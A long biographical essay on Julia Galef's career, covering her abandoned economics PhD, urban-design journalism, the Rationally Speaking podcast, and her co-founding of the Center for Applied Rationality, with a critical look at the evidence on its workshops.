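# Julia Galef: her career from science writer and podcaster to co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality and author of The Scout Mindset

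## Education, research work and early writing

Julia Galef (born 1983) is an American writer and speaker on reasoning. She hosted the podcast *Rationally Speaking* from 2010 to 2021, at first with a co-host, and in 2012 co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that teaches reasoning skills. Her book *The Scout Mindset* (2021) is about the motivation to see things as they are. Before starting the podcast, she spent roughly a decade trying and then leaving political science, economics, academic research and urban design.

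Galef told Wiblin (2017) that her career shifts had "mostly been epistemological in some way", in *Julia Galef on making humanity more rational, what EA does wrong*, an interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She meant that she kept finding a field's questions interesting but its ways of answering them too weak. She gave this account about ten years after some of the events, and people tend to make their pasts sound more orderly than they were. Some of it can be checked against what she was publishing at the time.

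Galef's interest in reasoning predates her career. In *Julia Galef*, a Farnam Street podcast interview, she said she had no great answer about where it came from, but guessed that it came from her parents, who were unusually good at changing their minds when they met a good argument or a new fact.

### Degrees and research jobs

At Columbia University, Galef first planned to major in political science. She liked the questions but was frustrated by the answers, a problem she attributed mostly to the difficulty of the questions and only partly to the people asking them. Political scientists cannot randomly assign constitutions to countries or rerun history with one event removed. She switched to economics, then to statistics, and received her BA in 2005.

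As a student, Galef worked as a research assistant to social scientists at Columbia, and after graduating she did the same kind of work at MIT and Harvard. She spent a year at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation for economists. She spent another year writing case studies on international economics for Harvard Business School, according to *My Story*, a page on her website. She then began a PhD in economics but left after one year, in about 2007.

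She had doubts before she started, but she told Wiblin that she had already spent years preparing for an academic career and didn't want to give up too quickly. She left partly because she is a generalist who likes to talk to many people about many subjects, and an academic has to be narrow, at least until tenure. Her other reason was that she distrusted how social scientists worked, having seen how some papers were put together. She remembered a professor who ran small surveys in advance to find out which wording of a question was most likely to give the wanted result, then used that wording in the published study. The professor felt no compunction about doing this or about telling her.

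Testing questions in advance is good practice when researchers do it to catch confusing wordings, but not when they choose the wording that gives the result they want. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a professor hopes to show that most people favour a new tax. He tries four wordings on 50 people each and finds support of 40, 44, 48 and 60 per cent. He then puts the fourth to 2,000 new respondents and reports a majority. The new sample will remove the part of the gap between wordings that was due to luck, but not the effect of the fourth wording itself, because a larger sample only measures the biased answer more precisely. Readers see a large, apparently sound survey and never learn that the other three wordings found no majority. In the same interview, Galef praised preregistration, in which researchers file their plan before they collect the data, but it would not expose this trick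 unless the plan had to disclose the trial runs.

A single professor is only anecdotal evidence. Galef left some years before the replication crisis of the 2010s, when researchers discovered that a large share of published findings in psychology and neighbouring fields did not hold up in repeat studies. The crisis makes her early worry look sound, but it may also have sharpened her memory of it, since bad methods were a common topic in her circles by 2017.

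Galef granted that good research was being done and that she could have done some herself if she had really tried, but she objected to the incentives. Universities reward researchers who publish a lot, and a researcher who throws away the flattering wording gets fewer publishable results than a colleague who keeps it. She thought academia was hard enough without that handicap. This seems to me hard to fault as one person's reason to leave, but a field with bad habits needs careful people to stay, and it would get worse if every careful student left for the same reason.

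As a career decision this is hard to fault, though if every careful student acted on it the field would only get worse.

Galef also relied on financial help when she left graduate school without a job. Friends and family gave her places to live, and her parents paid her a monthly stipend. For at least a couple of years in New York, she did not have to support herself fully and could explore what to do next. She said she was lucky to have this help and that not everyone gets it.

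### Urban design

Galef planned to work as a freelance journalist and learn about interesting projects by writing about them. Some of the commissions she could find were about cities, and for a year and a half, around 2008 and 2009, she thought she would go into urban design and architecture. She liked complex systems, which had also drawn her to economics, and the idea that the layout of a park or a waterfront could change how people behave there. But the field disappointed her. She told Wiblin that when she asked designers "How do you know?", they were confused or put off, or answered some other question.

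In May 2009 Galef reviewed a book by Peter Bosselmann, a professor of urban design at Berkeley, for the planning website Planetizen. In the review, *Observe, Transform, Model, Interpret*, she admired Bosselmann for running experiments and accepting results that contradicted him. He had expected enclosed spaces to give people a stronger sense of place, but gave the idea up after repeatedly failing to show it. In another experiment his team led people along two walks of equal length through the Berkeley campus. People enjoyed the more winding and varied walk more, but guessed that it had lasted almost 50% longer than it really had. Galef called his readiness to test the field's common sense "refreshing, and all-too-rare".

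Three months later, Galef (2009) was harsher in *Urban Design for an Urban Century*, her review of a book of the same name that illustrates five principles of good design with 70 case studies. She had written case studies for a living, and she objected that these did not describe how people used the places once they were built. Many of the projects had not been built yet, and she wrote that too many of the descriptions read like the firms' own promotional brochures.

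Galef did make this complaint at the time, but not always. In April 2009 she had written *Making A 'Playborhood'*, a warm article about Mike Lanza, an entrepreneur in Palo Alto who was turning his front yard into a gathering place for the neighbourhood, with a fountain, a sandbox and a picnic table with a built-in computer. Lanza explains his hopes and a planning professor explains how deep front lawns keep neighbours apart, but Galef does not ask for evidence that such a yard gets children playing outside. Workmen had only just begun paving it. The article also mentions that Galef worked at the Project for Public Spaces, a New York nonprofit whose seminar Lanza had attended and quoted with approval. Neither her 2017 interview nor *My Story* mentions that job. She may have thought it too minor to include (she told Wiblin that she tends to gloss over the whole period because it complicates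 the story), but it means she worked for a while in the field whose standards she later found inadequate.

The break was not complete. A short biography of her in Scientific American lists design among her subjects, along with science, rationality and philosophy. The biography seems to date from 2011 or 2012, because it mentions her 2011 blog and places her in New York, which she left in 2012.

Her claim explains why she left fields better than why she entered them. Dissatisfaction with the evidence explains why she left political science and much of why she left economics and design. It doesn't explain why she went from economics, which she found not rigorous enough, to urban design, which is less rigorous. As she also said, she made that move because commissions were available and the subject appealed to her. Asked around 2007 what she would ideally do, she said she wanted to spend as much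 of her life as possible talking to smart and interesting people about important things. Looking back at the opportunities that had helped her most, she credited the people she had met.

### Science writing and three movements

She moved on to science journalism because scientists, unlike designers, loved the question "How do you know?". She wrote for publications including Slate, Scientific American and the online magazine Religion Dispatches. Her November 2011 article for Scientific American, *You Say Embryo, I Say Parthenote*, was about stem cells from unfertilised eggs and the possibility that regulators control them too tightly. For Religion Dispatches she wrote *A Philosopher of Religion Calls it Quits*, about Keith Parsons, who had taught philosophy of religion at the University of Houston for a decade and founded a journal in the field. Parsons gave the subject up because he could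 no longer present the case for God to a class as a respectable position. He called the arguments a fraud but said he was not accusing the people who made them. The story probably appealed to Galef because she had also left a discipline.

By now she belonged to the skeptics' movement, whose groups promote science and critical thinking and examine pseudoscience and claims of the paranormal. She sat on the board of one of them, New York City Skeptics, and co-hosted its podcast. She also reported on the movement's troubles. Political Research Associates' *Julia Galef*, her author page for Religion Dispatches, includes the opening of an article from a skeptics' conference in Las Vegas, where people were tense after a long argument over sexism among atheists.

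She was also reading LessWrong, the forum around which the rationalist community formed. Its members try to correct the biases in their own thinking, relying heavily on probability theory. The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander recalls in *Book Review* that people interested in biases and decision-making gathered there and on a sister blog from about 2007. By about 2012, he writes, most had left for other projects, some in artificial intelligence and some in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Galef has been involved in the skeptic, rationalist and effective altruist movements. She told Wiblin that skeptics mostly defend the scientific consensus against misinformation and fraud, while rationalists and effective altruists worry more about which questions matter most, and she thought both kinds of work were worth doing.

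In 2011 she and her brother Jesse started a blog, Measure of Doubt. *New Rationality Blog*, a notice posted on LessWrong that April, recommended it for people without the patience for LessWrong's long essays. Galef commented on the notice that LessWrong had influenced her significantly, especially its series of essays on the use of words. The notice also pointed to a video in which she distinguished two meanings of "rationality" from the Hollywood version, a cold character with no feelings. Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs that are as accurate as the evidence allows. Instrumental rationality is choosing the actions most likely to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. A smoker who knows the exact risks but keeps smoking, despite wanting above all to live long, is epistemically but not instrumentally rational.

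### Are intuitions evidence?

*Are Intuitions Good Evidence* (Galef, 2011), written for the Rationally Speaking blog, is the best of the early essays. In it, she puts her usual question to philosophers. Following the philosopher George Bealer, she says that someone has an intuition when a proposition simply seems true to them, without help from the senses. Philosophers use intuitions much as scientists use observations. For example, utilitarianism, the theory that one should maximise total well-being, appears to require killing one healthy person and using the organs to save five others. Nearly everyone feels that this is wrong, and many philosophers count that feeling as evidence against the theory.

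Her first objection is that intuitions clash. G. E. Moore asked his readers to imagine two planets that no one will ever see, one beautiful and one full of filth, and thought the beautiful one was plainly better. Galef doesn't share this intuition, because she can't make sense of "better" where no conscious being experiences anything. If seeming true is a reason to believe, then philosophers have reason to believe both sides. Conflicting intuitions could still be evidence, as conflicting testimony is in court. A stronger objection comes from a remark she quotes by the philosopher Jonathan Weinberg, who suspects that people need the "right" intuitions to enter parts of philosophy. If so, agreement among the specialists is weak evidence, because it mostly reflects who was admitted.

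Some intuitions are false even though everybody shares them. There are as many whole numbers as positive fractions, though there seem to be more fractions because infinitely many lie between any two whole numbers. The fractions can be numbered one by one if they are listed in order of the sum of top and bottom (1/1, then 1/2 and 2/1, then 1/3 and 3/1, and so on, skipping repeats). Similarly, an object dropped from a plane keeps the plane's forward motion and falls in a curve, but most people expect it to fall straight down. Mathematics and physics offer ways to catch such errors, but philosophy usually doesn't.

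Galef's last argument is about the origins of our moral intuitions. A sense of fairness helped our ancestors' tribes survive, and an aversion to incest was useful too. If usefulness is enough to explain why we have these intuitions, she asks, what reason is left to think they are true? This is her most interesting step and her least secure, because usefulness doesn't always count against truth. The belief that a tiger was near was useful because there was a tiger. Her argument works only if moral intuitions were useful whether or not they were true, and a philosopher who believes in moral facts will not accept that without further argument.

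Readers objected in the comments. One pointed out that it is reasonable to believe there is a squirrel in the garden, though nobody reaches that belief by argument. He added that every inference from past cases to new ones rests partly on judgments we can't inspect, but he still thought intuition was a poor guide to the big questions. Galef agreed that the line between self-evident reasoning and groundless intuition is fuzzy, and said she did not mean that every claim outside science and mathematics is baseless. She thought wide disagreement over whether something is self-evident was probably a bad sign.

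Her emphasis had shifted by 2017, when she told Wiblin that rationalists and effective altruists were probably relying too much on explicit reasoning. She still admired their willingness to take counterintuitive conclusions seriously. But when utilitarian reasoning seemed to recommend breaking a promise, she now wanted people to treat their discomfort as a reason to look for a flaw in the theory.

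## New York City Skeptics and the Rationally Speaking podcast

The blog that published Galef's essay on intuitions belonged to Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York. On 2 December 2009, he announced in *Why rationality?* (Pigliucci, 2009) that he and Galef would co-host a podcast under the blog's name. New York City Skeptics would produce it, with a new episode every two weeks. Before each recording, Pigliucci would post the topic on the blog, and on the show the hosts would discuss the most interesting comments.

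The first topic was whether being rational is worth the trouble. Pigliucci gave reasons for doubt: people are naturally bad at it, irrationality may make them happier, and many believe irrationality is linked to love and creativity. He also asked whether you should try to make other people more rational if their irrationality makes them happy. The episode came out on 1 February 2010, although a podcast directory, podm8's *Rationally Speaking Podcast*, dates it to 21 January.

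The early episodes covered both the skeptics' usual subjects, such as creationism and superstition, and philosophical ones, such as thought experiments. Judging by the titles on podm8, only eight of the first 23 episodes had a guest. In the others, the two hosts discussed a subject by themselves or answered listeners' questions.

Galef joined the board of New York City Skeptics in August 2010. From 2010 to 2015 she spoke at the Northeast Conference on Science and Skepticism (NECSS) in New York, which also hosted live recordings of the podcast. At the 2013 conference, according to Play Podcasts' *Rationally Speaking Podcast* episode guide, she moderated a discussion between Pigliucci and Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of Skeptic magazine, about whether science can tell us what is moral. In 2015 the Committee for Skeptical Inquiry, one of the movement's main organisations, elected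 her a fellow. She told Wiblin that NECSS was "sort of like my roots", because the podcast came out of it and the rest of her career came out of the podcast.

### The Straw Vulcan

Galef's best-known conference talk, given at Skepticon in 2011, addressed the worry that reason is cold. It was about the "Straw Vulcan", a term coined by the website TV Tropes for a caricature of rationality. The caricature is modeled on Spock, the half-Vulcan officer in Star Trek, who prides himself on logic and has little interest in love or beauty.

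Galef argued that Spock is a poor model because he isn't rational enough. He has seen humans behave irrationally again and again, but he still expects them to act logically and is surprised when they don't. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that he puts the chance of people acting logically at 90%, but they did so in only four of the last ten crises. His estimate should be closer to 40%. His failure to learn is a failure of epistemic rationality, and because he bases his plans on these predictions, it also makes him worse at getting what he wants.

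This is a good argument about Spock, but it shows only that he is a bad forecaster. A Vulcan who predicted human folly perfectly could still be cold. To answer the original worry, Galef needs her other definition, instrumental rationality, which serves whatever goals a person has, so someone who wants love or music can pursue them rationally. Some of Pigliucci's readers had made much the same point in 2009. One imagined a being of pure reason who wakes up and can't decide whether to eat, because nothing matters to it.

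Being rational can still mean losing a feeling one liked, because some feelings depend on false beliefs and may disappear when those beliefs are corrected. Another of Pigliucci's readers wondered whether an evolutionary explanation of love would diminish it. The Straw Vulcan argument also leaves open Pigliucci's question about people whose irrationality makes them happy.

### From two hosts to one

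Pigliucci left the podcast in 2015 to focus on other projects. In his last episode, recorded live at NECSS, he and Galef discussed what they had changed their minds about since the show began, according to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Rationally Speaking Podcast*. Galef then recorded and produced the show herself, as she explains in the history on the Rationally Speaking website, and nearly every episode became an interview.

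After Pigliucci left, Galef had to raise most of the objections herself. On the podcast's home page, she says she likes to ask guests what they have changed their minds about and which arguments against their own position they find strongest. She told Wiblin that her underlying purpose was to promote an approach to knowledge that she wished were more common. She wanted to know what counts as good evidence in a guest's field and how confident anyone in it can be. She most liked getting guests to think in real time instead of repeating answers they had given many times.

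These are good questions for a guest with a book to sell, who arrives with the case for it already prepared. Listeners can weigh a strong objection for themselves, and they learn from a silly one that the guest hasn't looked very hard. But guests who choose their own objections tend to choose ones they can answer, and anyone who has read the home page can prepare for both questions. The method depends on a host who knows enough to bring up what the guest left out.

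When two economists defended "price gouging" in emergencies on Rationally Speaking in 2021, Galef raised the counterarguments. She invited the philosopher Dan Fincke on because they had disagreed productively on Facebook, and they discussed NECSS's decision to withdraw Richard Dawkins's speaking invitation because he had tweeted a video comparing feminists to Islamists. In December 2020 she argued with the Harvard philosopher Michael Sandel about, among other things, whether cannibalism is wrong if everyone consents. Two months later, according to Play Podcasts, she asked the psychologist Jonathan Haidt to help her understand why she and Sandel had disagreed. She and the journalist Matt Yglesias, who had both supported the Iraq War in 2003, discussed what they had learned from being wrong.

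### Helen Toner on China

Galef's method both works and fails in the April 2019 Rationally Speaking interview *Misconceptions about China and artificial intelligence*. Her guest was Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had recently returned from China.

Galef asked whether the AI scientists Toner had met in China differed from American ones. Toner cautioned that she was drawing on about five conversations of any length. She said Western researchers usually had a thought-out view of what AI would do to society, even if she disagreed with it. The Chinese professors told her that AI would be a good tool and that they hadn't really thought about risks. She suggested that this might be because people in China learn early that strong opinions about society are dangerous, but that the professors might also just not have felt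 comfortable with her.

Galef offered another explanation, that public discussion of AI risk, which people like Elon Musk had helped spread in the West, might never have reached China. Toner replied that many of the Western conversations she had in mind took place before the subject was so widespread, and that researchers who dismissed her worries usually had others of their own, such as unemployment. This is the real-time thinking that Galef wanted, in which she proposed a rival explanation and Toner had to say what counted against it. Galef then moved on, though five conversations can't settle the matter and Toner's reply didn't rule out the rival explanation. Western researchers could have picked up the habit of discussing AI's effects on society well before Musk made one version of that discussion famous.

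Galef was less careful about statistics. She asked Toner whether it meant much that China published more papers than the United States on deep learning, the dominant technique in AI. Toner said the figure was somewhat informative but that people quoted it without caveats. She said the counts often seemed to be based on whether an author's last name was Chinese. Galef was astonished, and added that many people with Chinese names work at American AI companies.

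Galef didn't ask which counts worked this way. A skeptical host can easily accept a claim that debunks a popular number, but the omission is surprising from someone who had left urban design because designers couldn't answer "How do you know?". At least one prominent count used a different method. The 2018 report of the AI Index, which tracks statistics on the field, assigned authors to countries by employer. Toner had only said "often", so one counterexample doesn't refute her, but listeners couldn't tell whether the mistake was common or rare.

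The main misconception Toner wanted to correct was that China has a built-in advantage in AI because AI needs data and China has more people and weaker privacy rules. She thought each step of this argument was partly true. But data on Chinese consumers is little use for reading satellite images or driving cars, and she thought the United States was ahead in military data and probably in driving data. Galef raised the comparison of data to oil, which Toner recognised as the view she was arguing against.

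Galef thought the US government had done little to plan ahead for AI, and asked if Toner agreed. It was a leading question, but Toner didn't simply agree. She said the same was true of the government on nearly everything, and that it was more of a miracle when such a huge bureaucracy did plan ahead.

### Interviews on AI and catastrophic risk

In the show's early years, its discussions of AI were mostly about the nature of minds. In September 2010 the hosts discussed transhumanism, the movement to make people smarter and longer-lived through technology. According to Metacast's *Transhumanism*, they asked whether its goals were realistic and desirable. In 2013 they asked the philosopher Gerard O'Brien whether the mind is a kind of computer and whether people could be uploaded onto one. The following year, news outlets reported that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test,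 in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human. The hosts examined the report and debated how anyone could tell whether an AI was conscious.

Galef discussed catastrophe more regularly once she was hosting alone. In June 2015 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued for a halt to experiments that make viruses more dangerous to study them, because an escaped virus could start a pandemic. Kevin Esvelt, a scientist at MIT, argued in November 2021 that research meant to prevent pandemics was making people less safe. He and Galef also discussed his work on engineering wild animal species, which raises the same question of whether the benefits are worth the risks.

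The objection that people are bad at predicting the far future came up repeatedly in Galef's interviews on the subject. She discussed it in 2016 with Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and again in 2018 with his colleague Anders Sandberg, who thought the long-term future was worth studying anyway. She and Sandberg also explored whether people really care if humanity dies out. Two weeks before the Sandberg episode, she had interviewed the physicist Anthony Aguirre about Metaculus, his site for crowd-sourced predictions, and how to measure its accuracy, according to the episode list on the Rationally Speaking website. Forecasters can show skill on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody can yet score a forecast about the next thousand years, so the case for caring about the far future has to rest on arguments that hold even when prediction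 is poor.

In August 2017, the philosopher Amanda Askell came on the podcast to discuss what to do about disasters that are very unlikely but would be enormous. The episode began with Pascal's Wager, the argument that you should believe in God because you lose little if you are wrong and gain hugely if you are right. Askell isn't religious, but she argued that the wager is harder to rebut than most people think. She and Galef then discussed whether to round very small risks down to zero and whether to allow for the chance of being scammed, according to Play Podcasts.

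It is hard to decide when to treat a tiny chance of disaster as zero. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which would justify spending a lot on prevention. Rounding that chance down to zero means ignoring a risk that may be worth spending money to prevent. But if you never round down, anyone who invents a big enough disaster has an argument for taking your savings.

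Oxford philosopher Toby Ord was the guest on the second-to-last episode, in December 2021. He explained existential risks, including climate change, pandemics and AI, that could cut off humanity's whole future. He and Galef discussed how to estimate the probability of such events, what had led him to take them more seriously, and which he thought were underrated or overrated. Asking a campaigner about overrated risks is useful because campaigners have less reason to bring up dangers that people worry about too much.

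Galef's own beliefs are much less clear from the episode summaries. In 2017 she told Wiblin that she might leave her work on reasoning to focus on a particular global catastrophe if she came to think it was imminent and likely. She also said that thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about the arrival of superintelligent AI and whether it would go well. Her publisher's biography describes her as an adviser to OpenAI.

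### The audience

In the same interview, Galef said that a typical episode reached about 35,000 listeners and that a few reached around 100,000. She admitted she had done "embarrassingly little optimization" in seven years, saying she mostly did what she enjoyed and was pleased with whatever audience came. The last episode, in December 2021, brought the total to 263 episodes and about 230 hours of audio.

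It is harder to say whether the show made anyone reason better. Galef had been running advertisements for GiveWell, which researches how much good charities do. Its founder, Holden Karnofsky, had been a guest in 2011. GiveWell told her that her podcast had brought in a disproportionate share of the donations from its advertising. Wiblin suggested that she had taught her audience well, and she replied that she might just have "chosen them well", since the two are hard to tell apart. She was right to be cautious, because people who already care about evidence are more likely both to enjoy an hour-long discussion of the methods of economics and to give to GiveWell. Separating the two effects would require comparing similar people who did and didn't listen.

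### Skeptics and rationalists

Galef contrasted skeptics, who defend the scientific consensus, with rationalists and effective altruists, who ask which questions matter most. Her podcast shifted from defending the consensus toward asking those questions. Early guests included Eugenie Scott on creationism and Donald Prothero on science denial. Later guests discussed whether deworming pills reduce poverty and whether healthy people should give a kidney to a stranger. The shift began while Pigliucci was still a host. In September 2012, the year Galef co-founded CFAR, the two recorded an episode on applied rationality. Pigliucci (2012) introduced it in *Applied Rationality* by telling listeners that they had already heard plenty about biases.

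The best argument for the rationalists' approach is that attention is limited. A person who spends ten years refuting astrologers may be right every time and still do less good than someone who finds a neglected disease to work on.

Pigliucci doesn't seem to have answered the comparison directly, but his history suggests a reply. In 1997, he was a biologist in Tennessee when he heard that local politicians wanted to bring creationism back into schools, according to QMUL Emotions Blog's *Massimo Pigliucci on philosophy clubs and the Community of Reason*. He campaigned for local schools to hold a "Darwin Day" instead, and a skeptics' group then asked him to join. Creationism in Tennessee may not have been the world's most important problem, but it was local and he knew the subject. Skeptics can also say that they know when they have won an argument about creationism, while a rationalist who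 picks the far future as the most important question may never find out whether that choice was right.

Skeptics also do more than defend the consensus. Galef and Pigliucci devoted an episode to what is wrong with peer review and interviewed the physician Ben Goldacre about how drug companies distort the evidence on their own products.

The skeptics' case is weaker on results. In one of Pigliucci's last episodes, the hosts asked the magician James Randi, a pioneer of the movement, whether skepticism had shaped public opinion in any significant way. A skeptic who can't answer that has the same problem as Galef, whose audience of 35,000 doesn't show whether her podcast changed anyone's mind.

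## The Center for Applied Rationality and the Update Project

By 2011 Galef had come to see good reasoning as something people invent. In *My Story*, she describes her growing interest in "mental technologies", concepts or ways of thinking that help people improve the world. The Golden Rule and the idea of trade are early examples, and the scientific method and the randomised controlled trial are later ones. Psychologists had already built a clear picture of human irrationality. She thought people should ask how their biases affect their judgment on problems such as estimating catastrophic risks, and then develop mental technologies to overcome those biases.

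The controlled trial is her best example. A doctor who gives a drug to 100 patients and sees 70 recover doesn't know how many would have recovered anyway. If the doctor tosses a coin to decide who gets the drug, she can compare the two groups. The method works even if she badly wants the drug to succeed. It took people thousands of years to come up with the idea, though a student can learn it in an afternoon, and there could well be more inventions like it.

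In io9's 2012 article *Why you're probably not as rational as you think you are*, Galef argued that people urgently needed to think more rationally. She said that evaluating new technologies or holding off epidemics was far more complex than anything the human brain evolved to solve, and that wishful thinking about such decisions was too risky.

But the controlled trial reduces reliance on doctors' judgment without making them any less prone to wishful thinking, and it spread partly because regulators and journals came to require it. So the example supports changing the rules of institutions at least as well as it supports training individuals, the approach Galef and her colleagues chose.

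### Founding CFAR

In late 2011 Galef heard that some friends of friends in Berkeley had raised money for a nonprofit to improve human rationality. After meeting with her a few times, they invited her to move from New York and co-found it. CFAR opened in early 2012 with Galef as its president.

CFAR grew out of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Anna Salamon was training new people there in 2011, according to Vice's *The ‘Rationality’ Workshop That Teaches People to Think More Like Computers*. She taught so much rationality in that job that she decided the exercises were worth developing in their own right. At her test workshop, one participant, a mathematics PhD student named Andrew Critch, impressed her so much that she made him an instructor halfway through. Michael Smith, who also goes by Valentine and had a doctorate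 in mathematics and science education, answered an advertisement. Galef joined within several weeks.

Salamon had a more specific purpose for CFAR than Galef did. She had worked on AI risk since 2008, when by her estimate the field amounted to about five full-time jobs. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), Salamon recalls that she wanted CFAR to give people working on AI risk a community where they would feel less alone.

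### What a workshop taught

Workshops lasted three days at first and later four or more. The full fee was $3,900, though some participants had scholarships. CFAR's sample schedule opens by rejecting the "straw Vulcan", the caricature that Galef had attacked in her Skepticon talk. On the first evening, participants wrote a "bugs list" of problems they wanted to solve in their lives, and they used these problems for practice in later classes.

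*58 minutes with … Julia Galef* (Wallace, 2021) describes one of the techniques, goal factoring, as breaking a goal into smaller pieces. Suppose a woman writes on her bugs list that she pays for a gym and hates going. She first writes down what she wants from the gym, perhaps better health and a reason to get out of the house. She then looks for a better way to get each of these, such as cycling to work and joining a choir. Finally, she imagines cancelling her membership. If she feels relieved, she can cancel, but if she feels reluctant, she has probably left out a goal (she may like being someone who goes to the gym), so she adds it and tries again.

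Galef also kept a surprise journal, in which she wrote down what had surprised her and what she must have been expecting instead. If she expected a class to find probability dull and half the students stayed behind with questions, she might forget that one evening. But after four similar entries in a month, she would have to admit that she underestimates her students. Because such a journal leaves out correct expectations, it can show which way someone errs but not how often. To learn how often, she would have to write down her predictions in advance and score them all.

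Some techniques took only seconds. Galef told io9 that she often caught herself dismissing an argument because it came from a pundit she disliked. When she did, she asked herself whether she would still think it a bad argument if her favourite blogger had made it.

In about 2015, Galef reported on the *Projects* page of her website that CFAR had run over 20 workshops in the United States, Britain and Australia and had a network of over 500 alumni. CFAR sometimes taught at companies such as Facebook, but it mainly looked for individuals who wanted to improve the world, including researchers, teachers and philanthropists. In 2013 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pledged $100,000 a year for five years to send Estonian students to CFAR, which would cover about 25 places a year at the full fee. The physicist Max Tegmark said that CFAR had been "instrumental in the birth" of the Future of Life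 Institute, which he co-founded to study global catastrophic risk.

### Did the workshops work?

In the summer of 2012 CFAR ran a small controlled trial of its workshops. It admitted 50 people but let only 25 of them, chosen at random, attend. Both groups and people close to them filled in surveys before the workshops and again about a year later. Those who attended became less neurotic, meaning less prone to anxiety and low moods, and more confident that they could achieve their goals.

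These results are encouraging, but Dan Keys, CFAR's own researcher, warned against relying on them in *2015 Longitudinal Study*. The trial measured many outcomes in few people, so some differences could easily have appeared by chance, and the ones that stand out tend to be overestimates. A simple comparison of two groups of 25 can reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which would be very large for a long weekend of classes. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 400 people in each group, more than CFAR had taught in its first few years.

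CFAR taught people to face unwelcome evidence, so its failure to publish the full results by late 2015 was embarrassing. A member of one of the 2012 control groups complained that this made him trust its later research less. CFAR replied that it had thought the trial too small to be informative, but that not publishing had been a mistake.

Keys's 2015 study was larger but had no control group. He compared the answers participants gave shortly before a workshop with those they gave about a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. Their average age was about 27.

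He measured changes in standard deviations. A change of 0.3 would move an average participant to about the 62nd percentile of the original group. The largest improvement, 0.45, was in how people said they approached projects, for example by planning for obstacles. They also said their emotions helped them more and hindered them less (0.41) and they were more satisfied with their work (0.36). Happiness rose by 0.19. They reported finding a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before. Income, hours worked and satisfaction with friendships didn't change significantly.

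Participants rated themselves, and the workshop had taught them which answers were good. Keys acknowledged this and advised putting less weight on the answers about planning for obstacles and about emotions, which came from the two measures that improved most.

People who got little out of a workshop may have been less likely to answer its survey. Keys checked this by following up with the people who hadn't replied from the last two workshops. He got answers from 42 of 48, and the average improvement in those groups was the same as in the whole sample. This is good evidence that the missing answers didn't distort the results much.

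Keys had a harder time showing that people wouldn't have improved anyway. He pointed out that happiness and emotional stability don't usually rise during people's twenties, and that participants who answered after 15 months had improved no more than those who answered after six. This is evidence against steady growth, but someone who signs up when their life feels stuck may still feel better within six months and then stay at that level. Keys asked five CFAR staff whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point in their lives. On average they leaned very slightly towards a high point, but all five stressed that they were guessing.

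Participants became more satisfied with their romantic lives, mainly because more of them had partners (67%, up from 58% a year earlier). Satisfaction hardly changed among those with partners. The workshop might have helped some participants find partners, but many people in their late twenties find one anyway. Without a control group, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase was due to the workshop.

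The study provides even less evidence about whether participants' beliefs became more accurate. Keys tested calibration, the match between people's stated confidence and how often they are right. He also tested whether irrelevant numbers swayed participants' estimates and whether the wording of a question changed their choices. None of these tests found a significant bias even before the workshop, so they couldn't show an improvement.

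The fourth test was a logic puzzle. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people say there isn't enough information, because they don't know whether Anne is married. Before the workshop, 34% of participants got it right, and afterwards 43% of a different set did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

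The best evidence for CFAR is about instrumental rationality, and most of it comes from the participants themselves. Galef's argument about catastrophic risk depended on how accurate participants' beliefs were and what effect participants had on the world, but Keys wrote that neither was a focus of the study.

In 2017 she described the same gap in the whole field, telling Wiblin that there was perhaps ten times as much research showing that people's judgment is flawed as there was on improving it. Most of the research on improvement tested whether people who had just heard about a bias still showed it in a laboratory that day. She wanted long studies of real decisions, which she said were rare because they were expensive. CFAR followed people for a year, which is more than most of that research did. It didn't use a control group because it would have had to recruit people who wanted to come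 and then keep them away for a year. Readers suggested a cheaper design, following people who had shown an interest in CFAR but hadn't attended. CFAR replied that it had considered this and might use it in future.

Jennifer Kahn, who wrote about a CFAR workshop for The New York Times Magazine in 2016, found some techniques useful for changing her habits but disliked the groupthink, the jargon and the lack of privacy.

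### CFAR after Galef

Galef left CFAR in 2016. Wiblin didn't ask her why when he interviewed her the following year.

In December 2016 CFAR announced that it would concentrate on improving the thinking of people who work on existential risk, especially from AI. It argued that AI safety lacked good collective thinking more than it lacked supporters. One donor said he would probably stop giving. He thought that staff who worked and socialised almost entirely with people who put AI risk first would be tempted to promote only the methods of reasoning that supported that view. CFAR said it would keep running its general workshops, partly because an independent and varied community was good for the methods and partly because it needed the fees.

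The donor's worry applied to the earlier years too. According to Salamon, a large majority of CFAR's donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people concerned about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. She writes that she was scared about AI all the time and judged which participants were worth inviting back largely by whether they might do good safety work, give money or spread the rationalist culture. She now thinks that she and her colleagues claimed more authority than they had earned. Galef's page had described a much broader search for people who could do good. The two accounts could both be true if CFAR recruited broadly but paid most attention to the people its funders cared about.

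CFAR ran about sixty retreats between 2012 and 2020, and about 1,900 people attended one of its longer programmes. It was then mostly inactive for five years, apart from some experimental workshops in Prague in 2022. *Experimental Mini-Workshop (June 2025)* (Kingsley, 2025) describes how a plan to teach a few classes at a summer camp grew into a small workshop, which encouraged the staff to try more. They held full pilot workshops in California in November 2025 and near Austin in January 2026, and scheduled another in the San Francisco area for autumn 2026. About two-thirds of the material is from the old curriculum. The relaunch announcement, *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, describes one of the newer ideas, keeping "surprise logs" about one's own actions and reactions. All the instructors are part-time, and at the end of 2025 Salamon said that CFAR had no proven way to pay for itself.

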